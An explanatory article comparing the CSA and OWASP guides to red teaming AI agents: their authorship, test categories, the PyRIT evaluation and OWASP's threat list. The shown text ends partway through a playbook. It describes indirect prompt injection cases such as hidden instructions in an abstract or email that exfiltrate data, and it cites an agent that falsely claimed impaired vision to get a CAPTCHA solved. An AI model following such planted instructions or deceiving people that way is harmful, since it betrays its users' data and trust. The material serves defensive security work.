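# How the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP guides to red teaming AI agents differ

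## The two organisations, their shared authors and the basic terms

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, often keeping memory between steps. An agent misled by an attacker may use its tools to send a file, delete a record or pay an invoice, whereas a misled chatbot gives a bad answer. Since late 2024, two non-profits, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and OWASP, have published guides to finding and containing such failures.

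The CSA began with cloud security, and its working groups now also write guidance on AI. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025, sets out twelve categories of attack and gives testers steps to try for each (Huang, 2025). Ken Huang is the lead author, and about fifty other people contributed to the guide or reviewed it.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Programmers know it best for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious risks in web applications. The licence for its documents on agents lets anyone adapt them, even commercially, if they give credit and share their version under the same terms. The CSA reserves its rights and forbids readers to modify or redistribute its guide. A company can therefore copy OWASP's table of threats into its own handbook and edit it, but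 can quote the CSA's tests only as far as fair use permits.

OWASP runs two easily confused projects on AI security. The OWASP AI Exchange covers the security of AI in general and produced the CSA guide jointly with the CSA. The guide credits six AI Exchange leads, starting with Rob van der Veer. The GenAI Security Project grew out of a Top 10 list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2025) announced the wider project in March 2025, reporting over 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 community members. In a 2026 headline, OWASP put the community at over 30,000.

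The Agentic Security Initiative, led by John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario, writes the GenAI Security Project's documents on agents. Its first document was *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (*Threats and Mitigations* for short), and version 1.1 is OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025). A separate red teaming initiative in the same project wrote the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*. Another OWASP project helped to make the CSA guide with which people would compare these documents.

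### The terms, with one small agent

Huang uses an example to explain what an agent adds. An ordinary language-model application returns text when asked to summarise the latest research on quantum computing. An agent can be asked to monitor that research and raise an alert when someone announces a breakthrough in error correction. To do this, it searches several research databases, analyses the papers, stores what is relevant, checks again at intervals and sends the alert by email.

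*Tools* are the functions and outside services an agent uses to act. The research agent's tools are the databases' search interfaces and an email account. Developers can connect an agent to its tools through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

*Memory* is the information an agent retains. OWASP separates short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists. The research agent needs long-term memory so that it doesn't report the same paper every morning.

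If the owner now gives the reading to one agent, the fact-checking to a second and the alerts to a third, the result is a *multi-agent system*. The agents in such a system pass each other messages, tasks or data, sometimes with another agent coordinating them. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for this communication.

*Prompt injection* is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. OWASP traces attacks on an agent's goals to the lack of separation between data and instructions. The owner's orders and the abstract of a stranger's paper both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which one is a command. For example, an attacker could upload a paper whose abstract ends with a line telling any AI system to email its stored notes to an outside address. Specialists call this *indirect prompt injection* because the attack arrives in material the user asked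 the agent to read, not in anything the user typed.

There are several things a security team could do about that abstract, and the guides differ mainly in which of them they teach.

*Threat modelling* means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it, without necessarily attacking the system. OWASP takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the response was good enough. For the research agent, the team draws the design and notices that strangers write the abstracts, that the model reads them, and that the same model controls an outgoing email account. The team records its findings in a document. One entry would state that a planted instruction could make the agent send its notes to an attacker, and would propose a fixed list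 of permitted addresses. The team can write this before the agent exists, but the entry is still a prediction, because the model might never follow the planted instruction.

*Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an adversary does. A red teamer would put the poisoned paper into a test copy of a database, let the agent run and check the outbox. Huang warns that an agent's actions can vary even when its inputs are identical, so a single run is weak evidence. The tester repeats the attack with different wording and reports, for example, that the agent sent out the notes in seven of forty runs, with the logs attached. This result, called a finding, is evidence about one agent, in one configuration, against the attacks the tester tried. Even if all of those attacks failed, the agent might still be vulnerable to others.

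A *mitigation* is a control that prevents, detects or limits a threat. Here, the mitigation is a software change that makes the email tool accept only the user's own address. The model may still follow the planted line, but the tool won't send the notes to a stranger. The tester then has to check whether the change is enough. An attacker who runs one of the research databases might get the agent to put its notes into a search query instead, and the email rule wouldn't stop that. A threat model that covered every outgoing connection could have revealed this second route without running an attack.

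A team can have any one of these products without the others. Developers add many mitigations to software without a written threat model, and a red team can find a vulnerability that nobody fixes.

### A common origin in 2024

The CSA guide developed directly from a list of threats that Vishwas Manral of Precize, a security company, began in 2024. OWASP's documents are less closely related to that list.

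The firmest dates come from the public index record of Precize's code repository. Precize (2024) created the repository on 15 November 2024 under the name "OWASP-Agentic-AI", and the last recorded change was on 6 December. The repository's front page at that time, Precize's *OWASP Top 10 for AI Agents* (2024), was subtitled "Candidate Framework" and described the project as part of OWASP. It listed Manral as the first editor, credited with the initial document, and Huang as the second, credited with the overall editing and with converting the text to OWASP's format. The reviewers included Sotiropoulos and Del Rosario, who lead the Agentic Security Initiative that OWASP (2024) announced on 15 December.

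Precize's project then lost its OWASP label. A later front page, Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (2024), assigned the work to a body named the AI & Cloud Governance Council and no longer listed the two OWASP leads as reviewers. The 2024 date is the repository's. The index dates the last change to 6 December 2024, but that part of the record stopped updating the same day, so the new page must be later. Its roadmap had moved version 1.0 from January to February 2025, which suggests an edit early that year. Neither side gives a reason for the change. Perhaps OWASP now had an official initiative for the same job and did not want a second one.

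In the CSA guide, Huang describes his repository, "Top Threats for AI Agents", as the home of a cross-industry effort that he created using research Manral had initiated. By his account, his company, DistributedApps.ai, turned the threats into tests as an internal research project. The CSA's AI Organizational Responsibilities Working Group and the OWASP AI Exchange then jointly adopted the project, and more contributors joined from both. Precize's *Top 10 Agentic AI Security Risks*, on the company's website, also credits Manral as the initiator, but describes Huang as a significant contributor rather than the creator.

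The headings of the CSA guide's twelve categories match, almost word for word, the ten risks on Precize's front page of late 2024 and the two more it listed as planned. The later front page had already dropped three of the twelve, by merging them into others or leaving them to OWASP's list for language models. The CSA guide kept all twelve, so in this respect it preserves the 2024 list better than Precize's own repository does.

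In *Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP credits earlier work by the US standards agency NIST, the CSA, academic researchers, industry and vendors "such as Precize". The document overlaps with the CSA guide more in its contributors than in its text. Version 1.1 lists Huang as a core contributor, affiliated with DistributedApps.ai and the CSA. Idan Habler and Ron Bitton of the software company Intuit are also core contributors, and both worked on the CSA guide. The CSA guide lists Aruneesh Salhotra, who organised the content of Precize's 2024 list, as an AI Exchange lead. The two organisations remained in contact, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) names the CSA first among the organisations in the public consultation on OWASP's later Top 10 for agents.

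Both Precize and OWASP claim to have been first. Precize calls its work the first industry-wide effort to identify threats to agents systematically. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call the taxonomy in *Threats and Mitigations* "the first of its kind". Precize's list was public about three months before that taxonomy, and OWASP's own leads reviewed it. OWASP's claim therefore holds only if it means something narrower by a taxonomy, which it may.

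### The documents and their dates

OWASP dates its red teaming guide to January 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues date the other guides from the Agentic Security Initiative to between February and December 2025. They describe version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* as a minor update to match the new Top 10. OWASP (2025) released that Top 10 on 10 December, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 people.

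More documents in the same family followed in 2026. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* covered a new edition of OWASP's report on the state of agent security. OWASP also announced a new Top 10 for language-model applications and an Agent Control Standard.

| Title | Version | Date | Publishing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for AI Agents | Candidate framework | November–December 2024 | Precize, then under the OWASP name |
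| GenAI Red Teaming Guide | First release | January 2025 | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations | 1.0 | February 2025 | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
| Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide | No number | 28 May 2025 | CSA working group with the OWASP AI Exchange |
| Multi-agent threat modelling guide | First release | 2025, between February and December | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
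| Guide to securing agentic applications | First release | 2025, between February and December | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
| Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations | 1.1 | December 2025 | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | First release | 10 December 2025 | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
| State of Agentic AI Security and Governance | 2.01 | 2026 | OWASP Agentic Security Initiative |
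| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition | 2026 | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| Agent Control Standard | First release | 2026 | OWASP GenAI Security Project |

Comparing CSA with OWASP mostly means comparing a test manual with design documents. Huang puts threat modelling and mitigation outside the scope of his guide. He refers readers to MAESTRO, a method that divides an agentic system into seven layers, for threat modelling, and to another CSA working group for mitigation. He sends readers who want to test a model by itself to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*. OWASP wrote *Threats and Mitigations* for people who build and defend agents, and the document pairs each threat with controls. Because the two documents have different purposes, it would be unfair to mark the CSA guide down for having few controls or *Threats and Mitigations* for having few test steps. The *GenAI Red Teaming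 Guide* is a closer match for the CSA guide, though it covers generative AI in general.

The two documents overlap somewhat, so a team that follows either closely will do some of the work covered by the other. Huang ends with an outline of a testing project in which the testers also "develop actionable mitigation strategies", and OWASP includes red teaming among the controls it recommends for three of its seventeen threats.

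Shared authorship also makes agreement between the lists weaker evidence of a real danger than agreement between two independent groups would be. Both lists include actions that nobody can trace afterwards, for example, but these authors had edited and reviewed one another's drafts. The differences between the lists are probably more informative, because someone who knew the other list and still left a threat out, or gave it its own heading, is more likely to have done so deliberately.

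## The CSA guide: twelve categories of tests

The CSA guide is 62 pages long, and 43 of those pages cover tests. Huang sorts the tests into twelve categories and divides each category into numbered sub-tests, 86 in all.

| Category | What the tests check | Sub-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization and control hijacking | Whether an outsider can command the agent, and whether the agent can gain or keep permissions it should not have | 7 |
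| 2. Checker out of the loop | Whether the person or program overseeing the agent hears of trouble in time and can step in | 7 |
| 3. Critical system interaction | Whether the agent can do harm through machinery, connected devices or infrastructure | 7 |
| 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether someone can change what the agent is trying to do, or get it to hand over data | 9 |
| 5. Hallucination exploitation | Whether an attacker can provoke false outputs, and whether agents then act on them | 7 |
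| 6. Impact chain and blast radius | How far the damage spreads from one compromised agent | 7 |
| 7. Knowledge base poisoning | Whether bad material in training data, outside sources or stored knowledge changes the agent's decisions | 7 |
| 8. Memory and context manipulation | Whether the agent forgets its restrictions, keeps planted memories or leaks data between sessions | 7 |
| 9. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Whether agents can deceive, impersonate or misuse one another | 10 |
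| 10. Resource and service exhaustion | Whether an attacker can use up computing power, memory, service quotas or money | 7 |
| 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether tampered code, plug-ins or outside services can get into the agent unnoticed | 5 |
| 12. Untraceability | Whether investigators can establish afterwards who or what caused an action | 6 |

Many of these tests examine the people and software watching the agent more than the agent itself. Each of the first eleven categories has a sub-test with "monitoring" in its title, and the whole twelfth category is about records. In sub-test 4.1.4, the tester makes the agent repeatedly request sensitive resources, then checks whether anyone received an alert. Even if the agent's permissions blocked every request, the organisation would have a problem if nobody noticed.

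The categories also overlap. The guide's lead author told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak was a case of control hijacking, the first category. An attacker could email hidden instructions that Copilot would process without any action by the user, exposing files, emails and chats. A tester could have found the same flaw with the data exfiltration test in category 4, or by altering an outside source as in category 7. A team that works through the guide will probably find some flaws more than once, so the number of categories with findings doesn't reliably show how many separate flaws there are.

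The last three categories are the furthest removed from the conversation between user and agent. Category 10 includes "economic denial of service", in which the attacker leaves the agent running but sends it expensive requests to run up the cloud bill. The tester sends such requests at a high rate and checks for budget caps, cost alerts or throttling. Category 11 begins with the agent's development. The tester slips malicious code that looks harmless into the development environment and checks whether reviewers catch it, or swaps a trusted software library for a tampered copy. One sub-test covers malicious tools that reach the agent through MCP.

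For category 12, the tester runs an agent with its logging suppressed, tries to delete existing logs with the agent's own permissions, and then uses forensic tools to try to reconstruct what happened. Another sub-test sets off a chain of tools and follows the logs from the agent's first action to the last tool's activity. Huang considers this tracing essential to testing an agent from end to end, and also the hardest part, because there is no general way to cover every tool an agent might activate. The final sub-test checks that the logs are complete enough for an investigator but still contain no personal, payment or health data.

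### The format, and one test worked through

Each category opens with a short statement of its aim under the heading "Test Requirements". Sub-tests usually have a bulleted list of things to establish and a numbered list of "Actionable Steps". Five of the 86 sub-tests also give three example prompts each, and four of those five are in the first category.

Sub-test 4.1.2, on permission escalation, has all of these parts. An agent sometimes needs extra rights for one job, and the test checks whether those rights stay confined to that job. For example, the research agent described earlier might get administrator rights over its notes database for an hour to merge duplicate records.

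1. During that hour, the tester asks the agent for something that the rights allow and the job doesn't need, such as opening another team's records. The tester monitors the attempt and documents any unauthorised access.
2. When the merge is finished, the tester checks whether the extra rights have really gone. The step calls for situations in which revocation might be incomplete. Interrupting the merge halfway would be one.
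3. The tester strings together several jobs that need different rights, for example a merge, an export and a weekly report, and checks whether rights granted for the merge survive into the report.

The bulleted aims also include checking that an agent moving between online services run by different companies drops the rights it held in one service before it starts work in the next. None of the three steps covers this, so the tester has to devise one. The example prompts are requests for the agent to use its temporary rights for something else or keep them afterwards. They give the wording but not the test conditions, such as which rights the agent holds and how many times to ask.

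The first step has another gap. If the agent doesn't open the other team's records, either the model refused the request as improper or the database blocked it. A model that refuses one wording might comply with a slightly different one, so a careful tester would also send the same request directly to the database, using the agent's credentials. The steps in 4.1.2 don't include this check, although other tests in the category examine the agent's access controls separately.

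The guide's overview lists what the tester should deliver at the end, with one set of deliverables for each category. For the first category, these are the vulnerabilities and misconfigurations found, logs of the failures, and recommendations on managing and monitoring roles. The detailed tests don't list their own deliverables, so a tester who opens the guide at 4.1.2 has to turn back to the overview to learn what to write up.

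### The same format with several agents

The multi-agent tests in category 9 mostly have the same two lists, but they usually require the tester to control one of the agents first. Sub-test 4.9.4 simulates a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. In the three-agent version of the research system, only the alerts agent can send email. The tester takes over the reading agent and has it ask the alerts agent to send stored notes to an outside address. The tester then checks whether the system detects that the alerts agent has acted outside its role, and whether the alerts agent can tell a legitimate request from a spoofed one. As in 4.1.2, the danger is that authority is used outside the job that justified it, but here it passes from one agent to another.

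In other sub-tests in the category, the tester intercepts and alters messages between agents, or steals one agent's credentials and uses them to issue orders. In another, the tester sets up a feedback loop in which agents keep repeating the same task, and measures the computing resources this uses. To test for collusion, the tester deploys two agents that exchange matching false results and checks whether the system detects the coordination or trusts the agents more. The collusion test is the only sub-test outside the first category with example prompts.

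Sub-test 4.9.9 covers an attack in the other direction. An orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, reads the replies of the agents it manages and may use them to update its plans or memory. The tester plants instructions in one of those replies. This is an indirect prompt injection that arrives through a managed agent's reply instead of an outsider's document.

Two entries towards the end of the category depart from the usual format. 4.9.9 has no separate list of steps. 4.9.10 gives six steps for training AI agents to recognise attacks, deploying them on a network and retraining them on what they find, but it doesn't test the target system. Strictly speaking, the guide contains 85 tests and one proposal for a monitoring system.

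### Readers and exclusions

Huang writes mainly for experienced red teamers, penetration testers and agent developers who already know the principles of security testing. (A penetration tester breaks into systems with permission, usually over a shorter period and against a narrower target than a red team.) He uses terms such as command injection without much explanation, and he assumes a dedicated expert team, internal or external, will do the work. A small company whose two developers also look after security would have to cut the programme considerably.

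The secondary readers are again developers, along with security architects and people who work on AI safety or governance. Huang warns developers that the guide is not a guide to secure development, and architects that it does not cover architecture comprehensively. He warns governance staff that it does not address wider ethical or policy questions, and he expects them mainly to receive the red team's report. The Cloud Security Alliance's download page for the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists much the same groups without ranking them.

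Huang excludes threat modelling, risk management, mitigation, traditional application security testing and the testing of a model in isolation. The guide follows some of these exclusions more closely than others.

The CSA guide mostly stays out of threat modelling. It offers no new threat model, although Huang counts threat modelling among the skills testers should bring, and in sub-test 4.9.9 the tester starts by mapping what the orchestrator depends on. That mapping is a small piece of threat modelling, and it's hard to see how anyone could attack an orchestrator sensibly without it.

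The guide has no method for assessing or ranking risks, yet its closing project outline tells testers to rank their findings by severity. In the overview, Huang also recommends red teaming as a way for a business to compare the value and risk of all its agents. Readers who want to do either will need a method from another source.

An ordinary application tester would recognise much of the guide, including malformed commands, intercepted messages and tampered build files. Huang allows for some of this when excluding traditional application testing. Because agents are software, an attacker can compromise one by altering its deployment script, without manipulating the model.

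Sub-test 4.7.1, in which the tester puts poisoned examples into training data, is the hardest to reconcile with the exclusion of model-only tests. It does not flatly contradict the exclusion, because Huang excludes data poisoning only "in isolation" and 4.7.1 examines how the poisoning affects the agent's decisions. But a team that rents its model from a provider cannot change the original training data, so it can run the test only on data it uses to fine-tune the model, if it does any fine-tuning. One of the supply chain tests has the same limitation, because it requires the tester to alter the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

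Of its stated exclusions, the guide follows the one on mitigation least. In eleven of the twelve categories, the deliverables include recommendations, strategies or improvements. The category on critical systems asks only for findings and logs. Huang's wording leaves room for some advice, since he rules out "detailed remediation plans" and comprehensive fixes for an organisation. He seems to have in mind a paragraph of advice under each finding. But the tests contain no guidance on choosing a fix, so the quality of that advice depends on what the tester already knows.

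### No pass marks, severity scale or repetitions

None of the 86 sub-tests has a pass mark, a severity scale or a required number of repetitions. The guide comes closest to giving a number in 4.5.1, on hallucinations, where Huang suggests generating thousands of synthetic inputs, but these are near-duplicates of legitimate inputs, intended to provide variety. In other tests, testers record how long an alert takes to arrive, how long a system needs to switch to its backup, or how many refused questions it takes to work out the agent's hidden goals, but the guide gives no acceptable values. The only thresholds it mentions are limits already set in the system under test.

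This is a serious omission, given Huang's own warning that agents vary from run to run. One team could try each step of 4.1.2 once and see no failures, while another tries each step fifty times and sees four. Their reports on the same agent would differ even though both teams followed the guide.

On the last page of the main text, Huang encourages testers to agree on specific measures, but he treats the matter as "beyond the scope of this document". He suggests four: the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the percentage of attempted exploits that succeed, the time taken to contain a vulnerability, and the number of malicious actions that go undetected. The second requires a team to count its attempts, but Huang leaves the team to decide how many attempts are enough and what percentage is tolerable.

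Standard metrics are also one of six priorities in the guide's "Future Outlook". The others are autonomous red-teaming agents, automated testing of the actions agents trigger in other systems, secure coordination of several agents, alignment with regulation, and open-source tools. Under open-source tools, Huang lists ten tools and frameworks, some of which have the numbers his own tests lack. AgentDojo, for example, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases set in environments such as email clients and banking portals. It measures how often attacks succeed and whether the agent can still do its proper work. Agent Security Bench covers 27 attack and defence methods on 13 models, with a highest attack success rate of 84.3%. A team could use a benchmark like this to get a baseline for its model, and the guide's tests to check the permissions, logs and tools of its own system.

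He also writes that some tests "represent emerging practices rather than established standards" and that some may need tools that are still under development. The CSA sounded more confident in the press. *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) quotes CSA researchers who said that the guide "isn't theoretical" and that its techniques apply to real deployments in finance, healthcare and industrial automation. These statements can both be true because some tests are more mature than others. A competent tester can run 4.1.2 now with existing tools, whereas detecting collusion between agents is much less settled. The guide contains no results from any of those three industries that would help a reader judge that claim.

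### The PyRIT study

The most substantial published use of the guide comes from the organisations that produced it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange released on 15 June 2026, examines how far PyRIT can automate the guide's tests. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is open-source Microsoft software that sends hostile prompts to a language model and scores the replies.

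A PyRIT test starts with a set of prepared prompts. A control module sends them to the model, either singly or as a conversation that adapts to the model's answers. A scorer then rates each reply, either as yes or no or on a scale from one to five, and a database stores the whole exchange. The researchers ran PyRIT in an isolated environment and used it to test GPT-4, which was three years old when the study came out, through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service.

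For the authorization category, they designed three scenarios: a temporary promotion that the agent might abuse, a series of roles whose permissions might add up, and erratic switching between roles. These correspond to the three steps of sub-test 4.1.3, on role inheritance. However, PyRIT has no roles. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't natively model authorization or tool use, and that any permissions in its tests are "simulated constructs rather than enforced system controls".

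In the PyRIT test, the tester tells GPT-4 that it has been promoted and scores whether it refuses to act on the promotion. Sub-test 4.1.3 calls for actually giving an agent a higher role, so that the tester can see whether the surrounding system keeps it within bounds. A refusal in PyRIT is evidence of how the model reacts to a claim, but not of whether the access controls would have held if the model had gone along with it. The first step of 4.1.2 has the same ambiguity.

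A peer-review draft of the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) study has the more detailed measurement plan. It contains two sets of twenty prompts, one for memory poisoning and one for tool misuse, and each prompt goes to the model once. The drafters expected a well-guarded model to refuse more than 95% of the prompts and comply with fewer than 5%. The plan shows 18 refusals, one compliance and one ambiguous reply for memory poisoning, and 19 refusals and one ambiguous reply for tool misuse.

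Those figures are probably mock-ups rather than results, because they appear under the heading "Expected Output Format" and the first of the next steps is to carry out the tests. They also show two problems in the plan. With only twenty prompts, a refusal rate above 95% requires twenty refusals, so both mock results miss the target. The scorer can answer only yes or no, so it has no obvious way to produce the ambiguous category.

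The draft's memory test differs from the guide's more than its name suggests. In the guide's sub-test 4.8.3, the tester plants false information in the agent's memory and observes how it affects later tasks over several interactions. In the draft, the tester only tells the model in the prompt that it received some permission in the past or that someone has lifted a rule. The draft's test stores nothing in memory and has no later task.

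Two weeks after the study came out, the CSA's article *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) described the study's main limitation. If an agent replies that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can record and score the reply, but it can't observe whether the agent called the firewall's controls. The article recommends recording the real tool calls and comparing them with the replies. It lists the measures from the test plan but gives no rates.

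The study is useful for seeing what current software can automate, but it is weak evidence about agents because it tests GPT-4 answering prompts, which is close to the model-only testing that Huang left to another guide. The Cloud Security Alliance also found gaps in tracking an agent's state, simulating attacks on coordination between agents, and analysing behaviour over long periods. The guide's categories on memory, blast radius and multi-agent systems depend on these capabilities, so for now testers would have to do much of that work by hand or with other tools.

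Other published uses of the guide add less. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025), an article by the security company Snyk on applying the guide, goes through the categories and promotes Snyk's own testing tool but reports no test results. Snyk also says the guide recommends collecting every prompt that users send to an organisation's agents and training a model on them to identify new threats. The guide does not recommend this. The closest passage, in 4.9.10, is a recipe for retraining monitoring agents on security incidents and false alarms.

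### Criticisms

The outside comments in ReversingLabs are mostly favourable, but Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions wanted more on threats to identity, such as agents that assume roles without authorisation and weaknesses in identity systems that span several organisations. The guide already covers part of this. Role inheritance has its own sub-test, 4.1.2 includes checks on shared identity systems, and in 4.9.1 the tester verifies that agents authenticate one another.

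Mastrogiacomo's wider point holds up better. He asked for identity governance, which includes managing an agent's identity over its whole life. The guide has tests for removing temporary permissions and for establishing who owns an agent, but none for whether anyone closes an agent's account when the agent goes out of use. Abandoned accounts with working credentials are an old security problem, and companies that create agents freely will presumably leave many behind.

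Stuart McClure of Qwiet AI thought that gaps might emerge in future in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents before it answers. Category 7 already has tests for altered sources and corrupted knowledge bases, two obvious ways to attack such a system, and McClure's comment is too brief to show which attacks he thought the guide would miss. Melody Kaufmann, an author and instructor at O'Reilly Media, said that new kinds of agent could bring new risks and that teams should treat the guide as "a living document". The article quotes Huang at length on the dangers of agents but includes no reply from him to these points.

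The lack of pass marks, which doesn't come up in these comments, is arguably a bigger obstacle to using the guide than any missing threat. A team can add a test for abandoned accounts in an afternoon, but without an agreed number of attempts and an agreed scale, it can't compare results between years or between suppliers' agents.

### Revision history

As far as the record shows, the CSA has not published a revised edition of the guide. A reader who knew only the twelve categories might think it had, because an unsigned online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, dates the guide to August 2025 and describes a method in four phases: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting.

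However, the closing section of the May text already has the four phases and the same four measures of effectiveness that the summary lists. The categories and their numbers are also identical. Snyk, writing in November 2025, gives the release date as 28 May, and the Cloud Security Alliance's download page still had that date in October 2026, with no notice of a revision. The August date is probably a mistake. The peer-review draft of the PyRIT study does refer to the guide as "v1", which may mean that someone at the CSA had a second version in mind, but the introduction to the final study drops the label.

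What the CSA officially added in 2026 was the PyRIT study and the article about it. Neither changes any of the tests.

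## OWASP's Threats and Mitigations: six questions and seventeen threats

A team that has only a design for an agent can use *Threats and Mitigations*, whereas the CSA's testers need a working agent to attack. OWASP wrote the document for "builders and defenders" of agents: developers, architects, platform and quality engineers, and security professionals. It explains what an agent is before discussing attacks.

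The document has four main parts: a reference architecture, a table of threats numbered T1 to T17, six yes-or-no questions that pick out the threats relevant to a system, and six playbooks of controls. Three example threat models follow.

### An architecture instead of a formal method

The reference architecture is a diagram of a typical agent. An application takes a request in ordinary language and passes it to one or more language models, which work out what to do. The application then calls services, such as built-in functions, local code or outside websites. The diagram also includes the agent's long-term memory and any databases it searches before answering. A second diagram shows multi-agent systems.

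Something can go wrong in each part of the diagram. In the research agent from the first section, an attacker could plant a false memory in the notes database or misuse the email account. OWASP also names ten common agent patterns, such as the "reflective agent" that criticises its own output, to give people shared terms for discussing designs.

OWASP considered established threat modelling methods but adopted none. STRIDE sorts threats into kinds such as spoofing and tampering, and PASTA works through simulated attacks in stages. Both come from traditional security, and a team would have to extend them to AI. MAESTRO, the seven-layer method, already does this for agents, but it also covers ordinary software and machine learning threats, which OWASP wanted to leave out. OWASP also thinks formal methods can put newcomers off.

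This makes the document easier to start with, but its catalogue has no procedure for ranking the threats, and none of the seventeen has a likelihood or severity rating. For ordinary software weaknesses, readers have to consult other references, including OWASP's lists for web applications and language models. OWASP recommends that practitioners choose a method that suits their organisation, so it evidently expects some of them to use the catalogue as part of that method.

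### The questions and the threats

OWASP asks six questions about a system, here slightly reworded:

1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take towards its goals?
2. Does it rely on stored memory to make decisions?
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations?
4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need people's involvement to reach its goals or work properly?
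6. Does it depend on several interacting agents?

A "yes" selects the threats with that question's number in the last column.

| Number | Threat | What goes wrong | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false data in the agent's memory | 2 |
| T2 | Tool misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into doing harm with tools it has permission to use | 3 |
| T3 | Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | 3 |
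| T4 | Resource overload | An attacker uses up computing power, memory or outside services | 3 |
| T5 | Cascading hallucination attacks | A false output spreads through memory, tools or other agents | 2 |
| T6 | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker changes the agent's plans or goals | 1 |
| T7 | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent does something harmful or forbidden to reach a goal | 1 |
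| T8 | Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can establish what the agent did or why | 1 |
| T9 | Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user | 4 |
| T10 | Overwhelming human in the loop | Human reviewers get more requests than they can check properly | 5 |
| T11 | Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code | 3 |
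| T12 | Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | 6 |
| T13 | Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent works inside the system | 6 |
| T14 | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits trust and delegation between agents | 6 |
| T15 | Human manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead a person who trusts it | 5 |
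| T16 | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A | 3 |
| T17 | Supply chain compromise | Harmful models, libraries or tools get into the agent | 3 |

The fourth question can mislead. If a system takes orders from anyone without checking who they are, the truthful answer is "no", and a team that follows the questions literally will skip T9, even though impersonation is easiest in such a system. The first question has a milder form of the same problem, because an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps can still have poor logs (T8).

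OWASP also defines T7 in two ways. In its table of threats, the agent develops a harmful strategy "without direct malicious input". In the fuller description, attackers can cause the behaviour through prompt injection. One scenario involves no attacker. An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, and falsely claims to have impaired vision. Filtering hostile emails would not stop such an agent, so a team needs to know which kind of T7 it is dealing with.

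### The enterprise copilot

OWASP applies its list of threats to an enterprise copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's emails, files and calendar and to company systems such as customer records. (The other two examples are a home security agent and an agent that handles expense claims.) OWASP lists the copilot's threats without working through the questions, but it's easy to work out which answers lead to them.

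The copilot plans its own steps, so the answer to the first question is "yes" and T6, T7 and T8 apply. It keeps memories between sessions, so T1 and T5 apply as well. Its access to the calendar and customer records adds T2, T3, T4, T11, T16 and T17. It acts under the employee's identity, which adds T9, and it works with a person, which adds T10 and T15. There is only one agent, so the answer to the sixth question is "no" and T12, T13 and T14 do not apply.

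That leaves fourteen threats, but OWASP's model of the copilot has eleven. It omits T4, T5 and T10 without giving a reason. All three could happen. For example, an attacker could send emails that trigger resource-heavy searches, or the copilot could save a wrong figure from one summary and repeat it in the next. Perhaps OWASP thought them less pressing for a personal assistant. The questions therefore produce a list of candidate threats, and someone has to decide which ones to address.

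For eight of the eleven threats, OWASP's example involves indirect prompt injection, so a single email can count as several threats. For instance, an employee might ask the copilot to summarize an inbox in which one message contains hidden instructions to find salary files and email them to a stranger. If the copilot follows them, it has departed from the employee's request (T6), misused a legitimate tool (T2) and acted in the employee's name (T9). If it also delivers a normal summary, the employee notices nothing (T7), and without logs nobody can reconstruct the theft (T8). As with the CSA's categories, a team that counts entries could record five problems that all stem from the same entry point.

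### Playbook 3 against one attack

In OWASP's own example of tool misuse (T2), a hidden instruction makes the copilot search the employee's data for sensitive information and put what it finds into a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker. The controls for T2 are in Playbook 3, which covers tools and supply chains. Like the other playbooks, it has three steps: proactive (prevention), reactive (response) and detective (monitoring).

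1. **Proactive.** Under just-in-time access, the copilot gets a tool only while a task requires it. An employee who wants an inbox summary doesn't need the calendar, so the calendar stays off and the attack fails. But if the employee has asked the copilot to arrange a meeting, the calendar is already on. The playbook also recommends running tools in a sandbox, cut off from the wider network. That wouldn't help much here, because a calendar tool needs an outside connection to send invitations.
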